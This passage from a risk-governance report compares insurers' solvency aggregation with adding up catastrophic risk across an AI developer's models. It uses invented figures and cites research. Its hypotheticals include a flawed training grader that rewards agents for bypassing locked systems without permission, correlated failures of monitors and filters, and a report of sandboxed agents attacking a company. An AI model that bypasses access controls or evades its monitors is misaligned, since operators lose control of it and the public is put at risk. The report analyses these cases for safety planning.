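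The insurer would still have €60 million, so it could pay its policyholders, but it would almost certainly be far below its SCR. It would have to raise new capital or cut its risks quickly. EIOPA asks insurers to consider whether they could raise money when other insurers are trying to do the same, as they probably would be in a recession this severe.

A stress test doesn't estimate how likely an event such as a recession is. The board has to judge whether the event is plausible enough to prepare for, and staff may be tempted to choose scenarios the company would survive. They can't do this in a reverse stress test, because they start by assuming the company has failed.

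For the example insurer, this means finding events that would cost €230 million. Even if it suffered the one-in-200 loss for all three risks in the same year, it would lose €200 million and have €30 million left. The staff therefore have to look for something the three separate figures do not show.

An insurer's reliance on reinsurance might expose it to losing all of its own funds. A storm that causes €150 million of claims would normally cost the insurer only €40 million, because its reinsurers would pay the other €110 million. If the same storm bankrupted those reinsurers, the insurer would have to pay the full €150 million. If its investments also fell by €80 million that year, its own funds would be wiped out.

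The formula assigns only €20 million to counterparty default, the smallest of the three amounts, but in this case a default would make the insurer fail after a storm it could otherwise have survived. The insurer could spread its cover among more reinsurers or ask them to set aside assets as security for what they may owe. Raising the correlation between default and non-life risk from 0.5 to 1 would add only about €5 million to the total and would not help the board decide what to change.

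Reverse stress tests depend on someone thinking of the right event. At AIG, for example, staff would have had to notice that the credit default swaps and the securities lending both depended on the mortgage market. The tests work best alongside the formula or an internal model, which can cover thousands of combinations of losses that nobody would think of as a scenario.

### Capital that cannot move

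Capital stuck in one subsidiary also limits the diversification benefit a group can count on. Suppose a group has two insurers in different countries, and each would need €100 million on its own. With a correlation of 0.25 between them, the square-root formula gives a group total of about €158 million, a saving of €42 million.

If each insurer holds half of that, or €79 million, and one loses €100 million, it is €21 million short. The other has enough to help, but its national supervisor may refuse to let the money leave, or the law may reserve some of it for particular policyholders. If no capital can move, the two insurers need €200 million between them to be as safe as they would be separately, so they cannot save the €42 million.

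The parent must justify this saving in the group ORSA. It must also record there any planned capital transfer that would materially affect a member of the group, along with the consequences. It cannot rely on the standard formula to justify the saving, because EIOPA designed the formula for single companies and then applied it to groups, so it can miss risks that arise only within a group. EIOPA's 2024 study is also of little help, because it left out diversification between group members and between countries.

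The obstacles are also likely to be greatest when the group most needs the money. In an ordinary year, a supervisor may not object to an insurer sending €21 million to a sister company abroad. In a crisis that affects both countries, the same supervisor will probably want to keep the money in the country in case the insurer's policyholders need it.

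## Adding up risk across several AI models

A developer's aggregate risk is the risk from all its models, deployments and internal uses taken together. To estimate it, the developer has to combine probabilities of harm, whereas insurers combine amounts of money. The arithmetic is simpler than the insurers' square-root formula, but knowing how the models' risks affect one another is hard.

### One harm and four models

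Suppose the fictional developer worries about one severe harm, a week-long power cut affecting a million people. Its risk team estimates the chance that each model will contribute to one in the coming year. The flagship's figure includes the version for law firms. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Who uses it | Yearly chance | Limit per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Customers and staff | 0.4% | 0.5% |
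| Open-weight model | Anyone who downloads it | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Small model | Customers and staff | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Successor to the flagship | Staff only | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Every model is within its limit, but the table does not show the chance that at least one will contribute to a power cut. If the four risks are independent, the chance that none does is 0.996 × 0.997 × 0.998 × 0.995, or about 98.61%. The chance that at least one does is therefore 1.39%, or about one year in 72.

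If no two models ever contribute in the same year, the four chances add up to 1.4%. If every riskier model contributes whenever a safer one does, the total is 0.5%, the same as for the riskiest model alone.

| Link between the risks | At least one model contributes | All four contribute in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 1.4% | Never |
| Independent | 1.39% | About 1 year in 8 billion |
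| Always together | 0.5% | 1 year in 500 |

The first two totals are almost equal because independent rare events rarely coincide. The last row has the lowest total but is not clearly the safest. The models make an average of 1.4 contributions per century in all three cases, but if those contributions always occur together, they fall in fewer years, and a year with any trouble involves 2.8 models on average. A developer therefore needs to estimate how much could go wrong at once as well as how often something will go wrong.

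### Accidents with separate causes

The simplest case is a set of unrelated accidents. A flagship agent at one electricity company might delete a control file by mistake, while the open-weight model at a company in another country misreads a sensor. Fixing one fault would not fix the other, so the chances add up. For these two models the total is 0.7%, which is above the limit that each model meets on its own.

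Risk adds up in the same way within a single model. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a harm can be very unlikely in any one interaction and much more likely over a year of interactions with many people. If the flagship has a 1 in 100 billion chance per task of causing the power cut, and performs 400 million tasks a year, its yearly chance is 0.4%.

The developer has to put its figures in the same unit before it adds them. It cannot add a chance per task in one report to a chance per year in another until it knows how many tasks are done each year. The teams also need to treat uncertainty the same way. As the same paper explains, a cautious assessor may use the top of an uncertain range, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation may use the bottom. A total that mixes the two is neither a cautious estimate nor a best guess.

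### Interchangeable routes for misuse

A criminal group that wants to attack a grid operator may need only one capable model. If any attack that would succeed with the open-weight or small model would also succeed with the flagship, the three public models create a combined risk of 0.4%, rather than the 0.9% from adding their individual risks. The group cannot use the successor, so that model adds a separate 0.5%, for a company total of about 0.9%.

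Largely interchangeable models can still add some risk. The small model may be cheap enough to attract people who would not have paid for the flagship, and the open-weight model runs on an attacker's own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it. The three models would be fully interchangeable only if they gave the same people the same chance of success.

This overlap makes it hard to judge models one at a time. If the developer withdrew the small model, attackers would switch to another model and the risk from misuse would stay at 0.4%. Withdrawing the flagship would reduce the risk only to 0.3%, because the open-weight model would still be available.

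Some developers measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what is already available. In this example, the flagship adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk from the other two public models, and the open-weight and small models add nothing. The marginal risks add up to 0.1 percentage points, but the chance of a successful attack is 0.4%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers compare their models with different baselines, including their own earlier models and those of competitors. It warns that absolute risk could rise unnoticed as the baselines move.

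When models are interchangeable, adding up each model's full risk counts the same attackers several times, and adding up only the marginal risks can leave most of those attackers out. The developer has to estimate the risk with all three public models available, then repeat the estimate with one removed.

### One fault behind several models

Models can also fail for the same reason. Suppose the developer used the same program to grade all four models during training, and it wrongly rewarded agents for getting around locked systems when they should have asked for permission. The fault might cause little trouble until a bad security update locked thousands of companies out of their systems. Agents running on all four models might then try to get past the locks on the same day, some in the networks that control power grids.

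Suppose this shared failure has a 0.2% chance of occurring in a year, and the rest of each model's risk is separate. That leaves 0.2% for the flagship, 0.1% for the open-weight model, nothing for the small model and 0.3% for the successor. The chance that at least one model contributes is then about 0.8%, well below 1.39%.

Although the figure is lower, a much worse outcome is now more likely. All four models have a 1 in 500 chance of failing in the same year, compared with about 1 in 8 billion if their risks were independent. Several regions could lose power at once, without enough engineers and spare parts to restore them all. Customers could not safely switch to another of the developer's models, because it would have the same fault.

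A shared safeguard creates the same problem. For example, the developer's inventory shows that 3,000 copies of two models depend on the research sandbox. Shared software can also create it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, cites a flaw that affected every agent on Agentforce, a platform from the business software company Salesforce, and could have exposed customer data.

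It is uncertain how closely the failures of related models are linked. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation near one for a fleet of agents that share a base model, so it allows a financial firm no diversification benefit and the firm has to add up the full amounts for all its agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives two reasons to expect weaker links across the market: developers offer families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup from another developer.

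A backup helps most when a model stops working, but it cannot undo what an agent has already done to a control system. The point about model families is stronger, though it depends on what the families share. In the fictional company, the flagship and its law-firm version would probably fail together. The open-weight model might be less similar because it came from a separate training run, but that would not protect it from the faulty grader.

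### Risks that arise between models

So far, each possible power cut has counted towards at least one model's figure, which is why the total could not exceed 1.4%. But some harms occur only when models interact, and separate assessments can miss them.

Suppose an electricity trader uses flagship agents to buy and sell power, and hundreds of factories use the small model to decide when to run their machines. The factories respond to prices, and the trading agents respond to the factories. Each reaction makes the next swing in price larger, until so many machines start and stop together that the grid operator cannot keep the system stable. Testing either model with human traders and ordinary factories might not reveal a problem. If this has a 0.3% chance of happening in a year, independently of the other risks, the company's total risk rises to about 1.7%.

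Interactions between models can also weaken a safeguard. Suppose the successor would have a 5% chance of contributing to a power cut if nobody checked its work, and the small model, which reviews its logs, is expected to catch nine in ten dangerous actions. This gives the successor's 0.5% risk. But the small model learned from the flagship's answers, and if the successor has similar blind spots, the small model may catch only eight in ten. The successor's risk would then be 1%, and the company's total about 1.9%.

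The successor would now be over its limit, even though the small model's own figure would not have changed. A good assessor could find the problem by testing the small model on logs from the successor, because it might look more reliable on logs from older models. Misusers can also combine models to get help that no single model would give them.

Interactions between models are hard to estimate because few people test for them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most assessments examine models in isolation, and methods for settings with several agents remain underdeveloped. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, agents left messages for one another, which shows that interaction can matter in practice but not how often it would lead to severe harm.

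### Why the insurers' formula does not transfer

The insurers' square-root formula would give the developer the wrong answer. If the developer replaced the capital amounts with its four chances and set every correlation at 0, the formula would give √(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.5²), or about 0.73%, but the correct total for independent risks is 1.39%. With every correlation set at 1, the formula would give 1.4%, but the correct total for risks that always occur together is 0.5%.

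The formula overstates some risks and understates others because it estimates how much money an insurer might lose in a bad year. AI models have no equivalent of the insurer's diversification benefit, since an uneventful year for the flagship doesn't help people who lost power because of the open-weight model.

The developer could use the formula for amounts of damage instead of probabilities, but it would need reliable correlations. These are hard to estimate even in insurance, and there are fewer records for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, contrasts AI with flooding, where analysts can compare their predictions with records of past floods. The AI catastrophes that analysts try to predict have not occurred, and near misses are poorly documented.

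The models also change too quickly for a long record of failures to build up. An insurer can study decades of data on storms and share prices, but the fictional developer might replace its flagship model after a year. By the time it had seen enough failures to estimate a correlation, it would be selling different models with different safeguards.

Risk estimates can also be too low if they assume that safeguards fail independently. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 1 dangerous request in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same request only once in 10,000. But if the developer trained the monitor on the filter's decisions, the monitor may miss nearly everything the filter misses, so together they could miss close to 1 in 100. This would be hard to notice in ordinary use, because the two would agree on almost every harmless request either way.

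Jackson and colleagues find that most current calculations treat their inputs as independent and rarely justify doing so. They expect a model's abilities to improve together, so one that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Estimating how each pair of inputs is related quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Five inputs have 10 pairs, ten have 45, and a developer that tracked four risks for each of four models would have 16 inputs and 120 pairs.

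A stress test avoids much of this work. The developer can assume that the shared grader is faulty, list everything trained with it, and ask what would happen if all of it failed in the same week.

### What quantitative modelling can estimate

Researchers have begun to put numbers on parts of this problem, especially cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, proceed in six steps:

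1. Choose specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose evidence of an AI system's ability, such as its scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how a system with that ability would change each part of the estimate.
6. Combine the parts by running thousands of simulations with values from the experts' ranges.

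For a cyberattack, the central calculation is:

Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 50 groups each make four attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $5 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attempts to five and the chance of success to 3%, expected damage rises to $45 million. Breaking the estimate into these factors shows where the extra $25 million comes from, which helps a developer decide what to fix.

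An attack's chance of success depends on its steps. If the attacker must complete every step, the method multiplies the chances of completing each one. If any one of several independent paths would be enough, it uses the calculation that gave 1.39% for the four AI models. The method can also link attacks that share a cause, such as the attacker's skill, to that cause in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence others. A developer could represent its faulty grader in the same way, but it would still have to estimate how likely the fault was.

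The fifth step takes the most work. The experts estimate each value separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work by people who understand both AI and the risk in question. For this reason, Murray and colleagues also tried using a language model to simulate the experts.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated that the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage from seven of them. For the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from the narrow ranges they gave.

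The size of the increases is much less certain. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and the language model's estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes less than a tenth of theirs. The other eight scenarios have only simulated estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and expect their method to underestimate rare, very large losses. They also left out any new defences that companies might adopt.

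In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) add up the expected harm from different types of attack, then adjust the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model available to the public through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights. A developer could therefore give its open-weight model a higher factor than its flagship.

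The inputs are weak here too, because Anterola and colleagues chose their own values for illustration. They used an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons.

These calculations estimate how much harm AI of a given ability adds, so a developer cannot run them once for each of its models and add the results. If the same 60 criminal groups could use the flagship, the open-weight model or the small one, the sum would count them three times. Accidents inside the company need a separate calculation because they don't start with a criminal group. Jackson and colleagues also warn that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur.

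The numbers are more useful for comparing options than for certifying that a total is safe. Two calculations may give damage estimates that differ tenfold and still both show that replacing the shared grader would reduce risk more than withdrawing the small model. The developer can begin without precise numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a range of analyses, from identifying the worst case to plotting the probability of each level of harm and the analysts' confidence in each estimate.

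### From one reactor to a whole site

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with power plants that have several reactors. Their standard method, probabilistic risk assessment, uses rates of equipment failure and human error to estimate how often accidents will occur. It combines event trees, which follow what could happen after something goes wrong, with fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, 2025). Jackson and colleagues date the first large application to a study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975.

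For decades, nuclear risk assessments usually estimated the yearly frequency of serious fuel damage in one reactor. Analysts generally assumed that the other reactors on the site were working normally. A few studies considered accidents at more than one reactor, including work in the 1980s on the Seabrook plant in the US.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Three of the plant's six reactors had been running, and the fuel melted in all three. The accidents also made one another worse. An explosion at Unit 1 damaged hoses and cables that workers had laid to bring water and power to the reactors. Hydrogen from Unit 3 passed through shared pipework into the Unit 4 building, which exploded although the reactor there held no fuel.

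Shared equipment helped in one case. A generator at Unit 6 survived the flood, and operators used it to power Unit 5 as well. Both reactors reached a safe shutdown. Assessing either reactor alone would have missed this benefit.

After the accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which develops nuclear safety standards, worked with its member countries on methods for assessing several reactors together and published a technical approach in 2019. Analysts start from the existing assessment of each reactor and look for events that could strike the whole site, equipment the reactors share, identical parts that might fail for the same reason, and emergencies that would need the same staff. They then estimate how often at least one reactor on the site would suffer serious damage, and how often two or more would.

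An invented example shows why they need both results. Suppose each of two reactors at a site has a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious damage in a year. If the risks were independent, the chance of damage to both in the same year would be 1 in 10 billion. But if one-tenth of each reactor's risk comes from a flood that would seriously damage both, the chance is 1 in a million, 10,000 times higher. The chance of damage to at least one reactor falls slightly, from 2 in 100,000 to 1.9 in 100,000, so that figure alone would make the site with the shared flood risk look a little safer.

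AI developers have a harder job than nuclear engineers, who have records of how often pumps and generators fail, can find shared pipes on a drawing, and work with reactors that change slowly. The comparison is more useful as a guide to the order of the work. The IAEA's approach builds on the assessments of single reactors, and a developer could likewise keep its Model Reports and then examine what they leave out.

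Four AI models can fail in 15 combinations: one at a time, in six pairs, in four groups of three, or all together. The risk team could quickly set most of these aside and concentrate on those whose models share a grader, a sandbox or a monitor. In the fictional company, the pair of the small model and the successor should be near the top of the list because one checks the other's work, even though the small model has the lowest risk of the four on its own.

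## Setting a limit for the whole company

An insurer can set a limit for the whole company because it measures both its risks and its resources in money. The board can compare the insurer's overall solvency needs with its own funds and decide how large a margin it wants between them.

The insurer in the earlier examples has own funds of €230 million and puts its overall solvency needs at €166 million, which leaves €64 million to spare. Article 45 of Solvency II, as EIOPA publishes it, calls the boundaries an insurer sets for its own risk-taking "risk tolerance limits". Suppose the board sets a limit that own funds must be at least 1.3 times the solvency needs. The insurer must then hold about €216 million, so it is within its limit by about €14 million.

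The board can use the limit to assess new plans. If selling cyber insurance would raise the insurer's capital needs to €181 million, it would have to hold about €235 million, which is €5 million more than it has. The board could launch on a smaller scale, buy reinsurance, raise capital or drop the plan. Article 45(4) requires the insurer to use its ORSA in strategic decisions like this one. Under Article 45(7), the ORSA sets no capital requirement, so a cautious limit does not raise the insurer's legal minimum.

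### Why capital cannot absorb harm to the public

A developer that follows the Code sets its limits differently, normally by defining tiers of model capability for each type of systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. If the developer finds a model's risks unacceptable, the Code (Samwald et al.) requires it to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the model again.

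The tiers can stop one model, but they can't be combined into a limit for the whole company, because there is no way to add one model's second-tier rating for cyberattacks to another's first-tier rating for biological weapons. Even the "overall systemic risk" in Measure 4.1 most naturally means the total for a single model.

The developer also has no equivalent of own funds. An insurer's capital can absorb its losses because it owes its customers money. If a power cut kills hospital patients, the developer cannot undo those deaths with money.

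The damage may also exceed what the company could pay. Suppose a power cut would cost the public €5 billion and the company could pay at most €2 billion. If the chance of the power cut is 1% a year, the expected annual loss is €50 million for the public but no more than €20 million for the company. If no court held the company responsible, its own loss might be close to zero. A limit on the company's losses would therefore allow more risk to the public when the company was poorer or harder to sue.

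Ziosi and colleagues describe risk-bearing capacity, a technique from general risk management, as how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. This suits an insurer, whose customers depend on its survival. It suits a developer less well, because a developer might easily survive an accident that ruined other people.

A developer's limit therefore has to measure harm to the public, and raising money does not by itself let the developer take on more risk. An insurer can take on more risk after raising €50 million of new capital, but a developer that raises €10 billion does not make a power cut any less likely unless it spends the money on better safeguards.

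Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts banking rules to AI. Banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta proposes that developers do more testing and outside auditing of the riskier models they use internally, and add controls such as network isolation, fewer tools or a slower rollout. He also proposes a stricter tier for the most important AI companies, based on a company's overall footprint rather than any one model. He accepts that the comparison with banks is limited, because auditors have no balance sheet of AI capability to check and no institution could step in after a failure as a central bank can by lending.

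### Choosing a unit

The most direct unit for a company limit is the chance of a stated harm over a stated period. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this a risk threshold and distinguish it from a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do. Campos and colleagues suggest limits such as "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year". If the damage is hard to price, they would limit the probability of a described event instead. The fictional developer could allow at most a 1% chance in any year that one or more of its models contribute to a week-long power cut affecting a million people.

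A yearly limit suits a company's planning, but it can miss slow harms. Koessler and colleagues point out that someone might take several years to develop a biological weapon, so a 12-month limit would not count the attack. They also suggest that a limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because developers sell their services globally.

Another possible unit is expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Measuring every risk in euros would let the developer add the risk from cyberattacks to the risk from accidents. But a 10% yearly chance of €1 billion in damage and a 0.1% yearly chance of €100 billion both come to €100 million a year, even though the larger loss could overwhelm a small country. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators of other industries commonly set several limits when lives are at stake, with different probabilities for different numbers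 of deaths. The developer could likewise allow a 1% yearly chance of one regional power cut but only 0.05% for cuts in several regions at once.

Expected harm also does not yet work for every risk. Anterola and colleagues lacked a figure for biological weapons. They based their threshold for AI systems that automate AI research on the speed of AI progress instead, because such systems are not tied to one route to harm. A limit in euros would currently leave out two of the three risks they studied, so a developer would need separate limits for those.

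The Code lets developers express their estimates as anything from a word such as "moderate" to a range of probabilities and damage in euros. If the flagship model's team writes "moderate" and the small model's team writes "0.1–0.3%", the company cannot add the two estimates.

### Choosing a level

Koessler and colleagues describe three main ways to decide how much risk is acceptable: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. These methods can give very different answers. Across the industries and countries they cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

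The 1% limit in this example keeps the arithmetic simple, and no source recommends it. Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both think regulators should ideally set the limit. In US aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit for catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. Campos et al. wrote in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set its tolerance in such terms. They thought developers should do so until regulators acted.

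The level also depends on how much the limit covers. US regulators set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same as the three earlier limits combined.

By the same arithmetic, the fictional developer's limit of 0.5% for each of four models allows up to 2% for the whole company. A fifth model would raise this to 2.5%. The company already has a limit on its total risk, but nobody chose it, and it rises with every new model.

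A single limit can also encourage a company to stop improving once it is just inside. Many industries therefore use two. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer could adopt a similar scheme:

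| Company total | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Updates the total every quarter |
| 0.5% to 1% | Informs the board, makes every reduction with a reasonable cost, and estimates the effect of each planned release |
| Above 1% | Stops new releases and wider access until the total is back below 1% |

The Code has a similar rule for a single model. The developer must act if it can reasonably foresee that the model's risks will soon become unacceptable.

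### Dividing a limit of 1%

The fictional developer's four models have a cautious total risk of 1.4%, so it has to cut 0.4 percentage points to meet its limit. It could reduce every model's risk in proportion, or restrict only the successor to the flagship, which staff use internally.

| Model | Now | Every model scaled down | Only the successor restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 0.4% | 0.29% | 0.4% |
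| Open-weight model | 0.3% | 0.21% | 0.3% |
| Small model | 0.2% | 0.14% | 0.2% |
| Successor | 0.5% | 0.36% | 0.1% |
| Total | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Scaling down every model seems fair, because each team gives up the same share and none has to argue that its product matters more. It also depends less on any one estimate, because a developer that has misjudged the successor has still reduced the risk from the other three.

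But it is hard to do. If the flagship's 0.4% came entirely from accidents spread evenly over 400 million tasks a year, the developer would have to cut them to about 286 million, and customers would lose more than a quarter of the service. If the risk came from misuse, cutting traffic would do little, since a criminal group could be among the remaining customers, and the developer would need to restrict who could use the model.

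Such restrictions may have to be severe. Anterola and colleagues considered a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They calculated that a developer would have to limit access enough to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the extra cybercrime damage below $1 billion a year. They chose many of the inputs themselves and present the result as a target for auditors to test, without claiming that any existing access programme achieves it.

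The developer cannot scale down the open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If it stays at 0.3%, the other three models have to share 0.7%, and their limits fall to about 0.25% for the flagship, 0.13% for the small model and 0.32% for the successor.

Restricting only the successor is much easier. The developer controls every copy, no customer loses a service, and the change could take effect the same day. The developer might keep the successor's agents away from outside networks and require staff to approve risky actions.

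This option has drawbacks too. Staff use the successor for research and cybersecurity tests, and cutting its risk to a fifth might end much of that work. Managers might then want to release it early, which would give them less control over how people use it. The 0.1% figure would also be right only if the new restrictions worked as well as the developer expects. The small model's checks on the successor's logs have already shown that such an estimate can be too low.

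Restricting the successor is still the better first step, because the developer can do it quickly and undo it later, but the restriction won't last beyond the successor's release. If the successor's risk were still 0.5% then, replacing the flagship with it would bring the total to exactly 1%, while keeping both on sale would return the total to 1.4%. Unlike a limit for each model, a company limit would make the developer decide whether to retire an old model when it releases a new one.

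Before dividing the limit, the developer should look for a cause of risk that several models share. In the earlier example, a faulty grading program accounted for 0.2 percentage points of each model's risk. Retraining all four with a correct grader would reduce the total from 1.4% to 0.6%. Even if nobody who had downloaded the open-weight model installed the new version, the total would fall to 0.8%. Retraining would also make several models much less likely to fail together.

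*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget for one AI system that limits how much risk its data, hardware and models may each contribute. Dividing a risk budget across a company is harder, because its parts have different customers, and different managers who may each want a larger share.

### Uncertain numbers

The most obvious objection is that the figures are too uncertain to add. Koessler and colleagues consider the lack of reliable estimates the main weakness of risk thresholds. If each of the four chances could be three times too high or too low, the total could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4.2%, and the developer could not be sure whether it was above or below the 1% limit.

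The same objection applies to a limit for one model. The flagship's 0.4% could be anything from 0.13% to 1.2%, so the risk could be above or below its 0.5% limit. The Code already requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though not necessarily in numbers. Adding the estimates doesn't make the total proportionally less certain than its parts. Some errors will cancel out if they are independent, and if all four teams use the same mistaken method, the total will be wrong in the same proportion as each estimate.

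The objection is a good reason not to let the number decide everything. Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or regulator, or to run further tests with outside evaluators. The developer could also set company-wide limits that don't depend on probability estimates, such as allowing no more than 2,000 copies in any research sandbox or never letting one model be the only check on another.

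Deliberately low estimates are a more serious problem. The developer could reach 1% on paper if every team cut its estimate by 29%, and an outsider would struggle to prove any single estimate wrong. Mehta describes how banks lowered their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions for their own models. International rules now require a bank's calculation of its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta suggests that AI companies use standard tables as a floor, disclose their own result and the standard one, and let outsiders audit the difference.

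AI has no established formula yet for setting such a floor. Mehta proposes multiplying the computing power used to train a model by scores for its autonomy and its reach. A powerful model in a sealed sandbox would otherwise score almost zero, so he sets a minimum score for reach. The Hugging Face incident supports this precaution, because the agents that attacked the company had started in sandboxes. He accepts that his scores are estimates based on other estimates and could give false assurance.

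Another safeguard is to ask different experts to estimate different steps of an attack, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, which makes it harder for one person to steer the final figure.

### One dangerous model within a safe total

A developer can stay within its company limit even if one of its models is too risky. If the successor had a 0.8% risk and the other three models had 0.05% each, the company total would be 0.95%, which is within the limit, but the successor would exceed the 0.5% allowed for each model.

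The developer therefore needs a limit for each model and a limit for the whole company. The Code already rules out proceeding with a model whose own risks are unacceptable, so a company limit can only be an additional test. The board's report should show the highest single risk as well as the total. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses a similar layout for AI systems. Assessors rate each scenario on a scale from 0 to 9, and the report card gives aggregated levels for groups of risks and the highest level found anywhere.

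Keeping both limits does not settle whether a developer may trade one risk for another. Ziosi and colleagues cite an established principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a risk if it has reduced other risks by at least as much. For example, a developer could withdraw the small model, which carries a 0.2% risk, and let the flagship's risk rise from 0.4% to 0.5%. The total risk would fall and the flagship would still be within its limit, but the people exposed to the flagship would be in more danger.

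Ziosi and colleagues found that criteria for accepting a combined risk are "often absent or left implicit" in developers' safety frameworks. General risk management has methods for combining risks, such as weighted sums, but few researchers have studied whether these work for frontier AI. Choosing the weights is hard because the risks include financial losses, deaths, damage to public trust and violations of rights. Ziosi and colleagues also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the overall risk unacceptable.

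For a company total, the answer should be yes, because one model's good record does nothing for the victims of another.

### Overlap with the Model Reports

Under the Code, signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate, and a Model Report may refer to information the developer has already given the AI Office. These provisions help answer a developer who objects that a company-wide assessment would repeat its already long Model Reports.

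A company-wide assessment could likewise take each model's estimates from its report and add only what the reports leave out. The four-model developer would mainly need to add the successor and examine the few pairs of models that depend on each other.

The objection is stronger for a company with one model and little internal use, because the two documents would be nearly the same. Such a company could reasonably add a few pages to its Model Report. The Code already lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail.

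A company total can also improve decisions by letting a developer compare risks that are assessed in separate reports. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies may set capability thresholds at different levels of risk without realising it. A developer might spend €20 million to reduce its cyberattack risk by 0.01 percentage points when the same money would reduce the risk of an equally serious accident by 0.1 percentage points. If it estimates both risks in the same unit, it can see that spending the money on accident prevention is ten times as effective.

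### Competitors' models

The hardest objection is that one company's total means little if its competitors sell similar models. A criminal group that loses access to the flagship may switch to a rival's model, so the developer would lose customers without making anyone safer. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, that its measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI takes other developers' behaviour into account when it assesses risk, and Anthropic makes some of its policy commitments depend on competitors.

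Koessler and colleagues warn against taking this reasoning too far. If each company counts the risks it expects from its rivals as part of the background, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

The objection also applies mainly to misuse. Other companies' models don't change the risk of accidents caused by the developer's agents, or the risk from the successor, which only the developer's own staff can use. A company total would therefore still be useful for accidents and internal use, even if every criminal could switch models overnight.

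Knowing each company's total would also help regulators estimate the risk from the whole industry. If five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a severe accident, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 4.9%. To keep the industry below 1%, each company would have to stay below about 0.2%. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, but their definition does not specify how to divide it among companies.

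Insurers face a similar problem when many of them hold the same investments. From January 2027, some must add a system-wide analysis to their ORSAs. They must still assess their own solvency needs, so an insurer cannot leave a risky bond out of that assessment just because its competitors hold the same one. Supervisors who receive several of these ORSAs can also notice risks that no single insurer would see.

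The Code contains no equivalent question for developers. Mehta suggests that a government body could collect reports from AI companies and look for links between the companies, such as shared cloud providers, training data or testing tools. The body would raise an alert if, for example, the same method of bypassing safeguards worked on models from two companies. He acknowledges that the necessary measurements don't exist yet and that banking regulators needed decades to develop theirs.

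Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum that every company would have to meet, though each could be stricter. No authority can yet enforce one, so a developer that sets a strict limit on its own may be at a disadvantage. Anterola and colleagues also note that California's SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing a shared standard. A company that wrote a 1% limit into its framework could therefore be penalised for exceeding it, while a rival with the same models and no limit would not be.

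## Judging the company-wide reports published so far

AI developers have started to publish documents that deal with more than one model. Five questions help to judge how close each document comes to a company-wide assessment:

1. Which models does it cover?
2. Does it count internal use?
3. Does it combine the risks?
4. Does it set a limit for the whole company?
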